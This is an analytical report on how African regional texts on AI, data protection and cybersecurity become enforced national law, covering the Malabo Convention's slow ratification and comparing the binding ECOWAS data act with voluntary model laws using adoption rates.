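# What predicts whether regional AI frameworks become enforced national law

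## How a regional text becomes enforced national law

A regional AI framework is a strategy, set of guidelines, model law or treaty on artificial intelligence that a group of states adopts together. In most cases, a member state has to turn the framework into national law before any company or ministry must obey it. African states have done this, or failed to, with common texts on personal data, cybersecurity, trade and medicines. In July 2024, they endorsed a non-binding Continental AI Strategy through the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states. Their handling of the older texts is the closest thing to evidence about what they will do with AI rules.

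That evidence is easy to misread because saying that Africa "has a framework" can refer to a summit vote, a president's signature, a duty under international law or a fine that a company has paid. These can come years apart, and different people control each one.

### The bodies that write regional texts

The AU's supreme organ is the Assembly, where heads of state and government meet at least once a year. An Executive Council of ministers prepares the Assembly's decisions, and a Commission serves as the AU's secretariat. Africa also has eight regional economic communities (RECs), blocs of neighbouring states that make common rules. Four of them have written texts on data protection, according to *RECs*, King'ori's (2024) survey for the Future of Privacy Forum: the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which now has twelve members, the Southern African Development Community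 (SADC), the East African Community (EAC) and the Economic Community of Central African States (ECCAS). Memberships overlap (Tanzania belongs to both the EAC and SADC) and the AU has a data treaty too, so a government drafting a statute often has several regional texts to choose from. King'ori counts this among the causes of the patchwork of national laws.

None of these bodies governs inside a member state. The AU's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, does not put AU law above national law (Barnard, 2015, *Legal reception in the AU against the backdrop of the monist/dualist dichotomy*). The EAC is an exception on paper, since its treaty gives Community laws precedence over similar national ones on matters the treaty covers. Everywhere, though, national authorities have to write regional policy into their own law and enforce it themselves.

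### From the summit to entry into force

A treaty has to go through the most steps. Experts and ministers first negotiate the wording. In one session, according to an African Union record, ministers cleared twenty draft instruments and sent them to the Executive Council and the Assembly. The Assembly then adopts the text. The African Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council*, in the edition before the 2021 revision, require consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority.

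Adoption settles a text's wording but doesn't oblige any state to act. It also takes little effort. The African Union's *Decisions on Draft Legal Instruments* show that in February 2022 the Assembly adopted a protocol on social protection in the same short decision as its own revised financial rules. AU lawyers estimate that the union produces about 85 decisions and treaties a year, according to The EastAfrican's *Non-ratification of AU treaties slows down Africa flagship projects' implementation* (2023). The AU doesn't control what happens next, because the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights has held that signature and ratification belong exclusively to the member states.

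Next, the state signs the treaty, usually through its president or a minister and often in a batch with others. Ghana's president signed eight AU treaties in one day on the margins of a summit in Addis Ababa, the news site MyJoyOnline reported. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, reprinted by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Signing alone does not oblige it to carry out the treaty. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Treaties and Protocols on Regional Integration* blurs this distinction by describing the decision to sign as legally binding in itself.

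Ratification is the formal act by which a state agrees to be bound by a treaty. A state that never signed can accede, with the same effect. The government generally puts the treaty before parliament first, and Kenya has required this by statute since 2012. Killander (2013) observes in *How international human rights law influences domestic law in Africa* that parliamentary approval is often a formality and that members debate treaties much less than national bills. If so, many treaties probably stall earlier, in a ministry that never sends them to parliament. The AU can do little about this. The EastAfrican quotes the Commission's acting secretary general as saying that some of the reasons countries have not signed or ratified are political and outside the Commission's mandate. The Commission's deputy chairperson says in the same article that the AU's sanctions for unpaid contributions or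 coups do not extend to unratified treaties.

After ratifying, the state must deposit the ratification document with the AU before the ratification counts. The deposit can come more than a year later. According to the African Union's (2024) status list for the Malabo Convention, its treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, Cape Verde ratified in November 2020 and deposited in February 2022. The list also shows that Benin signed in January 2015 but had not ratified by July 2024, and that Angola ratified without ever having signed. Senegal signed the African Charter on Statistics in 2010, ratified it in August 2023 and deposited within a month, according to AfricanLII, a free legal database.

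An African Union (AU) treaty enters into force once enough states, usually fifteen or half the membership, have deposited their ratifications. By the dates in the AU's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, this took under eleven months for the Constitutive Act, nine years for the Malabo Convention, and twenty-five years, from 1967 to 1992, for a convention on plant health. A study of seventy AU treaties, *The 'Flexibility' Standard in the African Union*, found that thirty-four had reached the minimum number of ratifications. A treaty in force binds only the states that have ratified it, which may be just fifteen of the AU's 55 members.

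### Instruments that skip some of the steps

ECOWAS set out to remove the slowest of these steps, national ratification. Its older obligations were mainly in protocols and conventions that each national parliament had to ratify, and ECOWAS says in *45th Ordinary session of the Authority of Heads of State and Government* that the resulting delays paralysed integration. Under the newer system, the heads of state pass Supplementary Acts, which bind all member states. The Council of Ministers passes regulations, which apply directly in every member state, and directives, which set binding objectives but let each state choose how to meet them. Recommendations are not binding. The binding instruments, known as community acts, enter into force after the ECOWAS Commission publishes them, without national ratification.

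ECOWAS leaders still needed a treaty amendment to make this change in June 2006. The amendment applied provisionally from signature and definitively only after nine states had ratified it (ECOWAS, 2006). The article *ECOWAS Law-making Regime* examines whether direct application is compatible with member states' constitutional procedures for adopting outside law. A community act removes the wait for ratification and entry into force, but each member state still has to write a statute wherever the act calls for a national regulator.

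The AU has similar powers on paper. Its rules before 2021 provided for regulations and directives, which became enforceable thirty days after publication. States that ignored them could face sanctions, up to the loss of transport and communication links with other members. Recommendations, declarations and resolutions were not binding. Yet the Commission's acting secretary general said in 2023 that AU decisions, unlike those of some other organisations, do not bind member states automatically. He is probably a better guide than the rules to what a government actually risks by ignoring an AU decision.

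Soft law is a text that states adopt without a legal duty to carry it out. One kind is the model law, a ready-drafted statute that a government may copy, adapt or ignore; SADC and ECCAS both offer one on data protection. Strategies and guidelines, such as the Continental AI Strategy, are looser still, since they set aims and leave governments to work out what a statute would contain. The steps between adoption and national statute do not apply to soft law, so a government that does nothing commits no legal breach.

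The line between hard and soft law is not sharp. Barnard draws on a scheme by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who rate an agreement by whether it is binding, how precise it is, and whether it gives a third party the job of interpreting or monitoring it. A treaty can fall short on the last two. Barnard's example is the 1992 UN climate convention, whose core articles on emissions are worded so cautiously that lawyers doubt they create real obligations. The scheme also helps explain why governments like soft law, which lets a state keep more control over its own affairs. Soft law may also let ministers avoid ratification, though Barnard adds that this makes a policy harder to implement if it needs funding, legislation or public support.

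### What a ratified treaty does inside a state

Lawyers divide states into monist and dualist. In a monist state, a ratified treaty immediately becomes part of national law, and courts can in principle apply it directly. In a dualist state, ratification binds the government towards other states but does not change national law until parliament passes an act. Domestication means turning a regional or international text into national law.

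In Africa the division roughly follows colonial legal traditions. Barnard lists sixteen French-speaking states whose constitutions echo Article 55 of the French one, under which a ratified and published treaty prevails over acts of parliament. Common-law states are mostly dualist. Section 12 of Nigeria's constitution, which BusinessDay quotes, gives a treaty the force of law only so far as the legislature has enacted it. But Namibia's constitution of 1990 and Kenya's of 2010 make ratified treaties part of the law. South Africa requires legislation, with an unclear exception for "self-executing" provisions, those specific enough for a court to apply as they stand.

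In practice, courts often depart from the theory of monism and dualism. Senegal is monist and had ratified the UN Convention against Torture, yet its courts refused to try Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad, under it until the government had amended national legislation. Nigeria is dualist, but it enacted the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights soon after ratifying it, and in the 1990s its judges used the Charter against military decrees meant to remove the courts' jurisdiction. Killander, who gives both cases, finds that international law has generally played little role in litigation in traditionally monist states and a larger one in several common-law countries.

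*The Monist Doctrine as a Catalyst for Integration in Africa* argues that monist states may have an advantage in carrying out trade agreements, but concedes that empirical research linking monism to better integration is limited. The advantage should be even smaller for rules on data or AI. When a treaty tells each state to set up an independent authority, monist and dualist states both need a statute to name the authority, give it powers and a budget, and fix the size of the fines.

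### The regulator, the first penalty and the three tests

Once parliament has passed the statute, the next steps are up to the executive. A president or minister appoints the regulator's members and the finance ministry funds the regulator, and either can stop the process by doing nothing. Cost is an obstacle, and the EAC's framework on computer law acknowledges how hard it is to run a data protection authority without adequate resources. The regulator then has to investigate someone, rule against them and win any appeal.

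A national law counts as enforced when it meets three conditions. First, the statute must be in force. A parliamentary vote is not always enough, because some acts take effect only after publication or on a set commencement date. Second, the law must have a working regulator, with members in office, staff, and active cases. Third, the regulator must have published at least one penalty or binding order under the statute.

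The invented country of Marenda shows how a country can pass one test and fail the next. Its parliament passes an AI act in March 2027 that takes effect in June. The act creates a seven-member AI commission, but the president appoints nobody and the commission gets no money in the budget, so Marenda passes the first test and fails the second. In 2029 a new minister fills the seats and borrows eleven staff from the telecoms regulator. The commission registers two hundred companies, opens complaint files and sends forty warning letters, so Marenda now passes the second test. By the end of 2030 the commission has published no fine or binding order, so Marenda still has no enforced AI law three and a half years after its act took effect.

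The third test is crude, since a single fine in ten years satisfies it but compliance secured through private phone calls does not. However, outsiders can check it.

None of the three tests shows that a regional text caused the national law. King'ori notes that Kenya and Uganda had begun data protection reforms before the EAC adopted its framework, which makes the framework's influence there hard to establish.

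### Candidate predictors

Eight features of a text, or of the state that receives it, might separate the cases that end in a penalty from those that stop earlier.

- Legal form: a government that ignores a treaty or a community act breaks a legal duty, and one that ignores a model law or a strategy does not.
- Sovereignty cost: governments may hesitate longer over rules that let outsiders inspect, judge or overrule them.
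- Breadth of subject: a text on one narrow matter needs one ministry and one statute, while a text on several needs agreement among many.
- Gain from joining, or penalty for staying out: market access, aid or a place on a blacklist gives a finance minister a reason to act that a summit declaration does not.
- Money and skills: drafting statutes and staffing regulators takes both, which is why UNDP's *Accelerating the Ratification and Domestication of African Union Treaties* set out to help six states, from Senegal to Mozambique, with Swedish funding.
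- A national body that wants the law: a central bank, a medicines regulator or a data authority can push a bill through years of changing ministers.
- Deadlines and peer review: a fixed date, and other states that examine and publish each member's progress, make delay visible.
- Type of government: *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization* (2013) argues that new democracies sometimes accept a high sovereignty cost on purpose, to tie the hands of their successors.

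## The Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection

The Malabo Convention is the AU treaty in force that is closest in subject to AI. Heads of state adopted it in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in 2014. It covers a fast-changing technology in which several ministries have a stake, so its record is probably the best single guide to how AU members would treat a treaty on AI. Nearly two-thirds of the members have not yet joined it.

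### From a ministers' declaration to entry into force

In the preamble, the African Union (2014) traces the treaty to the Oliver Tambo Declaration, which African information technology ministers adopted in Johannesburg on 5 November 2009. The AU Assembly took up the subject at its Addis Ababa summit a few months later. The UN Economic Commission for Africa had already been working with two West African blocs to harmonise their technology laws. *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention* (Diallo, 2024) describes the treaty as an extension of that work.

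A first draft appeared in 2011, and a French version, the African Union's *Projet de convention de l'Union africaine*, already covered electronic commerce, personal data and cybercrime, the three subjects of the final treaty. The slide timeline *The Malabo Convention* lists the next steps. AU technology ministers endorsed the draft in Khartoum in 2012, consultations ran into 2013, and opponents ran an online petition against it that year. The AU's committee on justice cleared the wording in 2014, and the Assembly adopted the treaty on 27 June.

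Under Article 36, the treaty would take effect thirty days after the fifteenth state deposited its ratification. Senegal was the first to do so, in August 2016, and Mauritania was the fifteenth, on 9 May 2023. The treaty entered into force on 8 June 2023.

### What a state takes on by joining

A party must pass laws on all three subjects. Its law on electronic commerce must require online sellers to identify themselves and display their prices, give a secure electronic signature the same standing in court as a handwritten one, and ban direct marketing to people who have not agreed to receive it.

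The data protection chapter is more demanding and more precise. Each party must set up, fund and staff an independent authority. Its members may not sit in the government, run a business or own shares in the technology sector, and no other body may give them instructions. The authority must be able to audit data processing, issue warnings, withdraw permits and impose fines, and companies can appeal. Most processing of personal data requires a declaration to the authority beforehand, and some kinds, such as work with biometric or genetic data, need its permission. Article 14(5), the provision closest to AI, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or other substantial effects on them.

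On cybersecurity, each party must write a national policy and strategy, put an institution in charge, and criminalize many acts, from breaking into computers and intercepting data to insulting people online because of their race, religion or political opinion. Parties also agree to require technology vendors to have independent experts test their products' security and to disclose the weaknesses found. Governments are now debating similar duties for AI developers.

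This chapter is worded more loosely. A party adopts the measures "it deems necessary" or "deems effective", so other states have little basis to object. None of the three chapters sets a deadline for a party to put its laws or its authority in place.

### When a party does nothing

The treaty provides for two responses to a party that ignores it. Article 32 calls for a monitoring mechanism that would report regularly to the Executive Council on each party's progress. Under Article 34, states in a dispute are to negotiate and, if that fails, try mediation, conciliation or another peaceful method they agree on. The article does not refer disputes to a court or set a penalty. A party can withdraw from the treaty on one year's notice.

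Diallo judges the Article 32 measures ineffective and the AU's means of persuading states very limited. The experts who drafted the treaty had proposed a stronger measure, a body to follow up ratifications through the RECs. It would have started with ECOWAS, whose members already had laws at least equivalent to the treaty. Diallo is certain that this would have shortened the wait for entry into force. This is a guess, since the body was never created, but the ratification figures give it some support.

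Citizens also have little power to enforce the treaty. Diallo holds that nobody can invoke it directly against a national authority until the state has transposed it into national law. Kandolo (2025), in *La ratification par la RDC de la Convention de Malabo*, disagrees in the case of the Democratic Republic of Congo, because its constitution is monist, meaning that ratified treaties apply without transposition. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because Kandolo accepts that the treaty's main purpose is to make states build laws and institutions.

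The same country may fall short of the treaty's requirements. Its Digital Code of 2023 provides for a data protection authority, but in August 2024 a ministerial order handed the authority's powers to the telecoms regulator. Kandolo considers the order unlawful and doubts that the arrangement meets the treaty's standard of independence. Ten months later the country became a party. If the arrangement breaches Article 11, another party can ask for talks, but the treaty provides for nothing beyond talks and mediation.

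### The rate of ratification

By 8 July 2024, the date of the African Union's status list, sixteen states had deposited instruments of ratification. Senegal was the first, just under 26 months after the convention was adopted, and the median time for the sixteen was about six years. None of the five African states on the Mediterranean coast had ratified, nor had Nigeria, Ethiopia or South Africa. EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force* questioned whether the treaty could win regional and international validation without states such as Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia.

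Signing the convention only moderately predicted whether a state would become a party. Of the 21 states that had signed, 8 had ratified (38%), and of the 34 that had never signed, 8 had acceded (24%). This comparison slightly understates how often signatories ratify, because six of them had signed only since December 2022. Among the 15 that signed earlier, 8 had ratified. Even so, half of all parties had joined without signing first, and the time from signature to deposit ranged from seven months in Rwanda to more than eight years in Mauritania.

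A share such as 16 out of 55 is hard to apply to another treaty because it depends on how long states have had to act. An adoption rate accounts for this by dividing the number of states that took a step by the total time during which states could have taken it but had not yet. The unit of time is the state-year, meaning one state waiting for one year.

- The 39 states that had not deposited by 8 July 2024 had each been free to do so for 10.03 years. Together they contribute 39 × 10.03 ≈ 391 state-years.
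- The 16 states that had deposited count only up to their deposit dates, from 2.1 years for Senegal to 9.6 for São Tomé and Príncipe. Their waits add up to about 99.5 state-years.
- The total is about 491 state-years, and 16 ÷ 491 ≈ 0.033.

So in any given year a state that had not yet joined had about a 3.3% chance of doing so. (Morocco was outside the AU until January 2017, but leaving out those years does not change the rounded figure.)

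Ratification started slowly. Only one state deposited before 2018, over about 192 state-years, a rate of 0.5%. From January 2018 to July 2024 there were 15 deposits over about 299 state-years, or 5%. Applying the average rate of 3.3% to a new treaty from the first day would therefore overestimate early ratifications.

### Counts since July 2024

The newest AU list available for this report dates from July 2024, and the AU's other records are older. In June 2026, the AU's online treaty register still gave May 2020 as the last update of its Malabo entry, although eight states had deposited their instruments between then and July 2024. Later counts come from sources outside the AU and disagree with one another.

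*The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025), a Chatham House commentary, lists 16 parties to the Malabo Convention at the end of October 2025, but that figure is almost certainly out of date. Kandolo reports that the Democratic Republic of Congo deposited its ratification on 27 June 2025, eleven years after the convention's adoption, and was the nineteenth state to do so. *Benin Ratifies Malabo Convention on Cybersecurity* (Quenum, 2024) reports that Benin's parliament approved ratification in January 2024, and the news site Orishas Finance reports that the country's ambassador in Addis Ababa later deposited the document. *The Malabo Convention*, from the advocacy group Youth Democracy Cohort, lists 20 parties for 2026.

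The sixteen states on the list, plus Benin and the Democratic Republic of Congo, make 18 named parties. If Kandolo's numbering is right, one more state had deposited its instrument by June 2025, and if the figure of 20 is right, another has done so since. The best estimate is 20 parties, and the minimum is 18.

This allows a small test of the adoption rate. At 3.3% a year, the 39 states outside the treaty in July 2024 would be expected to make about three more deposits by the end of 2026, for a total of 19. The new deposits are consistent with that rate, but the test is weak because there are so few events. A 3.3% rate would produce a total between 17 and 22 about nine times in ten, and the faster rate of 5% since 2018 predicts 20 or 21, which fits just as well. With the new deposits included, the rate for the whole period is about 3.1% if there are 18 parties and 3.5% if there are 20.

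Kenya has not yet joined the Malabo Convention, although its government has moved towards doing so. The Cabinet approved accession in 2025, and Otieno (2025) soon described Kenya as "formally acceding" in *Accession to the Malabo Convention and the Future of Data Governance*. The data protection regulator then consulted ministries, companies and civil society from 18 September to 6 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner closes consultation on accession* (2025). Nearly a year later, Naliaka (2026) reported in *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* that the National Assembly had still not approved the convention. Once it does, the government will still have to deposit the instrument of accession in Addis Ababa.

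### Why it has taken so long

Writers on the treaty offer five main explanations. Most of them rest on plausible reasoning and a few national examples.

Chatham House attributes the Malabo Convention's slow ratification to its structure. The treaty covers electronic transactions, personal data and cybersecurity together, while African countries have generally legislated on data and cybersecurity separately, with differing definitions of cybercrime and standards of evidence. A government that supports two of the chapters must also accept the third. This could slow ratification, but narrower treaties have not clearly done better. The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime alone, has gained 13 African ratifications since 2001, fewer than Malabo in more than twice the time, though it is a European text and non-members need an invitation to join. Two other treaties from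 the same 2014 summit, on a monetary fund and on the African court, were still not in force in June 2026. Malabo's breadth may have delayed it by some years, but AU treaties are normally slow to take effect.

A second explanation is that governments already had laws and saw no need for a treaty, or feared that it would conflict with them. Kenya is the best-documented case. Otieno notes that its 2018 and 2019 acts overlap substantially with the treaty, and Naliaka describes a policy brief in which Kenyan technology experts blame part of the delay on a belief that national law is more modern. South Africa has also developed its own statutes without ratifying. Diallo, using UN trade figures from late 2023, counts 33 African countries with laws on electronic transactions and personal data at a time when only 15 had ratified, so at least 18 had legislated without being bound by the treaty.

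Existing law does not always deter governments from ratifying the convention. Of the fifteen states that belonged to ECOWAS until 2025, seven had deposited their ratifications by July 2024, compared with nine of the other forty AU members. West African states had a regional data act from 2010 and had begun legislating earlier, so ratifying would have required fewer changes at home. Earlier laws seem to have made the treaty easier to join but also less useful. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether those laws followed the same template as the treaty, as Kenya's did not.

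Objections to the text itself predate its adoption, as the 2013 petition shows. Otieno still warns that governments could use the broad cybercrime provisions to restrict speech or expand surveillance, and the ban on insults based on political opinion is clearly open to abuse. But there is little sign that this worry held back ratification. Chatham House points out that African governments have often used their own cybercrime laws to impose broad limits on expression, and a regional court ruled in 2020 that parts of Nigeria's act could restrict it. Governments that pass such laws are unlikely to refuse a treaty for being too hard on speech. There is better evidence that governments were dissatisfied on other grounds. Several African governments cited Malabo's inadequacy when they backed the rival UN convention on cybercrime, which 21 African states signed within a week of its opening in October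 2025.

The dates best support the fourth explanation, that ratifying was nobody's priority. On the AU's list, the median gap between ratification and deposit is about three and a half weeks, so the years of delay came earlier, before governments had put the treaty through their national procedures. Sometimes the delay came after approval, when no opposition was left to overcome. The Democratic Republic of Congo authorised ratification in March 2023 and deposited 27 months later. Appeals from the AU also do little to make up for a lack of interest at home. *AU Urges Member States to Ratify Malabo Convention* (2018), from Ethiopia's state news agency ENA, reports a call for immediate ratification at a cybercrime forum in Addis Ababa. Guinea deposited on the forum's opening day, but it had already ratified in July. allAfrica's *African States Urged to Ratify Malabo Convention On Digital Rights*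 reports that seven years later the vice-chair of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights made the same appeal at a meeting in The Gambia, which had signed in 2022 but had not ratified.

Governments may have given ratification low priority because it brings few benefits they cannot get elsewhere. Kandolo expects ratification to give the Democratic Republic of Congo a legal basis for requesting help with cross-border investigations, and more credibility with foreign partners. Police forces have cooperated a good deal without it. In allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu cites an INTERPOL operation in mid-2025 in which 18 African countries and the United Kingdom made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million. Skweyiya-Gushu argues that the gap is a shortage of institutions that can work together under pressure.

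Finally, critics call the treaty out of date. Diallo lists AI, cyberterrorism and digital markets among the matters it omits or barely covers, and Youth Democracy Cohort adds that it does not define a personal data breach. The criticism is fair, but it does not explain the delay, because one state joined between 2014 and 2017, when the treaty was newest, and most of its parties joined after 2018. The outdated content can explain why some states still have not joined. It may matter more from now on, since the treaty offers few rules to a government that wants to regulate AI.

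### Bringing the text up to date

The slide timeline dates the arrival of "revisionists" to 2023, the year the treaty took effect. Diallo wants an updated text to include AI principles, including transparency, non-discrimination, reliability and accountability for developers and users, and proposes a standing body of experts to recommend changes at least once a year. Kandolo thinks calling the treaty obsolete goes too far, because its principles on consent, purpose and security apply to any technology, and suggests a protocol or revision for the newer problems.

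Only a party can propose an amendment to the convention. Under Article 37, it sends the proposal to the chairperson of the AU Commission, who passes it to the other parties within thirty days. The Assembly considers it at its next session, on the recommendation of the Executive Council, as long as the parties have had three months' notice. The Kenyan policy brief cites this rule as a reason to join, since ratification would let Kenya propose amendments on AI and cross-border enforcement. It also recommends that Kenya attach a declaration affirming its sovereignty over national-security data, which suggests that resistance to a stronger text would come from states' concerns about controlling such data.

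An adopted amendment would take effect only after fifteen states deposited ratifications again, because Article 37 applies the original treaty's entry-into-force rule to amendments. States that have already ratified the convention might move faster the second time. If they took as long as before, an AI amendment adopted in 2027 would take effect in 2036.

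## West Africa's binding data act and the voluntary model laws elsewhere

While the AU was still drafting the Malabo Convention, four regional blocs adopted their own texts on personal data. ECOWAS, in West Africa, passed a binding act in February 2010. The EAC, in the east, adopted recommendations that May. SADC, in the south, adopted a model law in 2012, and ECCAS, in central Africa, adopted another in 2013. All four took most of their content from European law, but only the ECOWAS act obliged governments to legislate. Comparing the four is about the closest thing in African lawmaking to a test of whether a binding text leads to more national statutes than a voluntary one.

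### The shared European source

The European Union paid for much of the drafting. In 2008 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, used EU money to launch the project Harmonization of ICT Policies in Sub-Saharan Africa (HIPSSA). According to King'ori, HIPSSA handled data protection together with electronic transactions and cybercrime, the three subjects that the Malabo Convention later combined. The project produced the SADC and ECCAS model laws, which share much of their wording.

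The ECOWAS act grew out of an earlier ITU and EU project that began in 2005. The EAC took part in HIPSSA but had already begun its own text with help from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Its task force met three times in 2008, when Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda had draft technology laws and Burundi and Tanzania had none. The task force left out detailed provisions to avoid interfering with those drafts. Its framework says it is not a model law and advises governments to follow international best practices, but does not identify any.

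The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive was the main template. Cottier and Greenleaf (2022), in *Data Protection*, trace the borrowing from the directive and a 1978 French law to Senegal's 2008 data law, then to the ECOWAS act, and then to the Malabo Convention. As an example, they cite a sentence in the Senegalese law that allows organisations to link data files only if this causes no discrimination or loss of rights. Seven other African laws contain the same sentence. Three are from ECOWAS members (Benin, Burkina Faso and Guinea), and four are from countries the ECOWAS act did not bind (Algeria, Congo-Brazzaville, Gabon and Mauritania).

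### What the binding act requires

The West African act was the first African multilateral instrument to deal directly with personal data (Alunge, *Africa's Multilateral Legal Framework on Personal Data Security*). Article 2 requires each member state to establish a legal framework protecting personal data (ECOWAS, 2010). Later articles provide for an independent authority and limit automated decisions, much as the Malabo Convention does. The act is part of the ECOWAS Treaty, and King'ori notes that the ECOWAS Court of Justice can hear claims that a state has violated it.

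The act's wording weakens the duties it imposes. Article 2 sets no deadline, so it is hard to say when a government that has not legislated falls into breach. Article 14 first requires every state to set up an authority, then adds that any state without one "shall be encouraged to establish one", which Liberia or Sierra Leone could have cited in its defence.

The voluntary texts are almost as strict on companies. The SADC and ECCAS models also have chapters on enforcement, and the SADC model contains an incentive that the ECOWAS act lacks. It restricts transfers of personal data to any country that has not adopted the model, including other SADC members, so each state that enacts it gives its neighbours more reason to do the same. King'ori finds that states and regional institutions have struggled to enforce these transfer rules, partly because the texts do not specify the legal process in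 detail.

### Which states legislated, and when

The table lists the states that belonged to each bloc when the bloc adopted its text, and the year of each state's first general data protection statute. Angola, Burundi, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania appear twice because each belonged to two of the blocs.

| Regional text | Statute before the text | Statute after the text | No statute |
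|---|---|---|---|
| ECOWAS act, 2010 (binding) | Cape Verde 2001, Burkina Faso 2004, Senegal 2008, Benin 2009 | Ghana 2012, Côte d'Ivoire 2013, Mali 2013, Guinea 2016, Niger 2017, Togo 2019, Nigeria 2023, The Gambia 2025, Liberia 2026 | Guinea-Bissau, Sierra Leone |
| EAC framework, 2010 (recommendations) | None | Kenya 2019, Uganda 2019, Rwanda 2021, Tanzania 2022, Burundi 2026 | None |
| SADC model law, 2012 (voluntary) | Seychelles 2002, Mauritius 2004, Angola 2011, Lesotho 2011 | South Africa 2013, Madagascar 2015, Botswana 2018, Zambia 2021, Zimbabwe 2021, Eswatini 2022, Tanzania 2022, DR Congo 2023, Malawi 2024 | Mozambique, Namibia |
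| ECCAS model law, 2013 (voluntary) | Angola 2011, Gabon 2011 | Chad 2015, Equatorial Guinea 2016, São Tomé and Príncipe 2016, Congo-Brazzaville 2019, DR Congo 2023, Cameroon 2024, Central African Republic 2024, Burundi 2026 | None |

Several of these laws are recent. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, by Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, lists Cameroon's and Malawi's among the new laws of late 2024. A statement by the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, which MyJoyOnline published in early 2026, mentions the laws of The Gambia and Burundi and names the four states in the last column as still lacking one. Liberia's minister of posts and telecommunications announced on 19 August 2026 that the president had signed the country's act, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026).

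Some entries are debatable. Cottier and Greenleaf counted Nigeria in 2022, a year before its act, presumably because its technology agency had issued a data regulation in 2019. Seychelles never implemented its 2002 law and replaced it in 2023, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*. The Congolese provisions are part of a wider Digital Code.

### Adoption rates by bloc

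The adoption rate works as it did for the Malabo Convention, except that whole calendar years are precise enough here. For ECOWAS, the calculation is:

- The nine states that legislated after the act waited 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 9, 13, 15 and 16 years, or 74 in all.
- Guinea-Bissau and Sierra Leone have each waited 16 years, which adds 32.
- The total is 106 state-years, and 9 ÷ 106 ≈ 0.085, or 8.5% a year.

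By early 2024, only seven of the eleven states had passed data laws. Over 99 state-years, that is a rate of 7.1% a year. The Gambia and Liberia have since passed laws, which has raised the rate.

SADC also had eleven members without a statute when it adopted its voluntary model law, and nine of them have since passed one. Those nine took a combined 71 years, and Mozambique and Namibia, which still have no statute, add another 28. That makes nine statutes in 99 country-years, or about 9.1% a year. SADC has reached the same number of new statutes as ECOWAS, which has a binding act, in two fewer years.

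| Group | Passed a statute | Whole period | To end of 2019 | 2020 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOWAS (binding) | 9 of 11 | 8.5% | 8.0% | 9.7% |
| EAC | 5 of 5 | 8.8% | 4.4% | 25% |
| SADC | 9 of 11 | 9.1% | 4.5% | 18% |
| ECCAS | 8 of 8 | 13.6% | 10.5% | 19% |
| No regional text | 6 of 9 | 5.2% | 2.6% | 10.8% |

The last row is a rough comparison group of nine northern and north-eastern states that had no data law in 2010 and whose blocs wrote no text on the subject. Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt, Ethiopia, Mauritania and Somalia have since passed data laws, while Eritrea, Libya and Sudan have not. The figures assume that no state without a law passed one later in 2026. One more law in ECOWAS or SADC would raise that bloc's rate by about a percentage point.

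In all four blocs, states passed data laws at more than twice the 3.3% rate at which AU members joined the Malabo Convention. Parliaments seem more willing to pass a data law than governments are to bind themselves to a treaty on the subject.

### Did the binding act do better?

Over the whole period, all three voluntary texts had a higher rate than the binding ECOWAS act. The gaps for the EAC and SADC are too small to mean anything. The ECCAS gap is larger but is based on eight states.

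Hogan Lovells' *Overview of data protection laws in Africa*, which predates Togo's 2019 law, counted data protection statutes in two-thirds of ECOWAS members but only seven of SADC's sixteen. By 2022, Cottier and Greenleaf counted laws in 11 of 15 ECOWAS states and 10 of 14 SADC states, nearly the same share. The binding act may therefore have led ECOWAS states to legislate sooner without increasing the share that eventually did.

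Even the early lead of ECOWAS is weak evidence that its binding act made a difference. By the end of 2019, six of the eleven ECOWAS states without a law in 2010 had passed one, compared with three of eleven in SADC. If those nine laws had been distributed at random among the 22 states, ECOWAS would have had six or more about one time in five. ECOWAS also had a two-year head start, and ECCAS, whose text was voluntary, was doing slightly better than either.

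Language divides the West African states more sharply than any of these factors. Eleven states had no data protection law in 2010, and all had the same duty to legislate. By 2019, all five French-speaking states (Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Mali, Niger and Togo) had done so, but only Ghana had among the six whose official language is English or Portuguese. Cottier and Greenleaf suggest that a common language makes it easy to copy a neighbour's statute, and French-speaking regulators also share a professional association and the French data protection authority as a model.

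Language cannot be the whole explanation, because only two of the six French-speaking ECCAS members without a law in 2013, Chad and Congo-Brazzaville, had one by 2019. The contrast with French-speaking West Africa is the best evidence in favour of the binding act. The act may have pushed governments that had a suitable text at hand, while putting little pressure on those that would have had to adapt one. But Mauritania, which left ECOWAS in 2000, copied from Senegal too and legislated in 2017, before Togo. The signatures on the act also give little support to the idea that states legislated because they had promised to. Guinea and Niger, both suspended from ECOWAS at the time, did not sign, yet they legislated before six of the thirteen states that did.

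### Why the timing cannot show cause

A statute that follows a regional text may not have resulted from it, because countries worldwide were passing data laws in these years. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, reports an average of 3.3 new countries a year since 1973 and 5.4 a year since 2020. The busy period makes up a larger share of the time since a 2012 or 2013 text than since a 2010 one, which biases the comparison with ECOWAS in favour of SADC and ECCAS. The group with no regional text shows the same acceleration, with its rate rising from 2.6% to 10.8%. That group's lower rate may reflect the lack of a text, but it may also reflect that several of its states were at war for much of the period.

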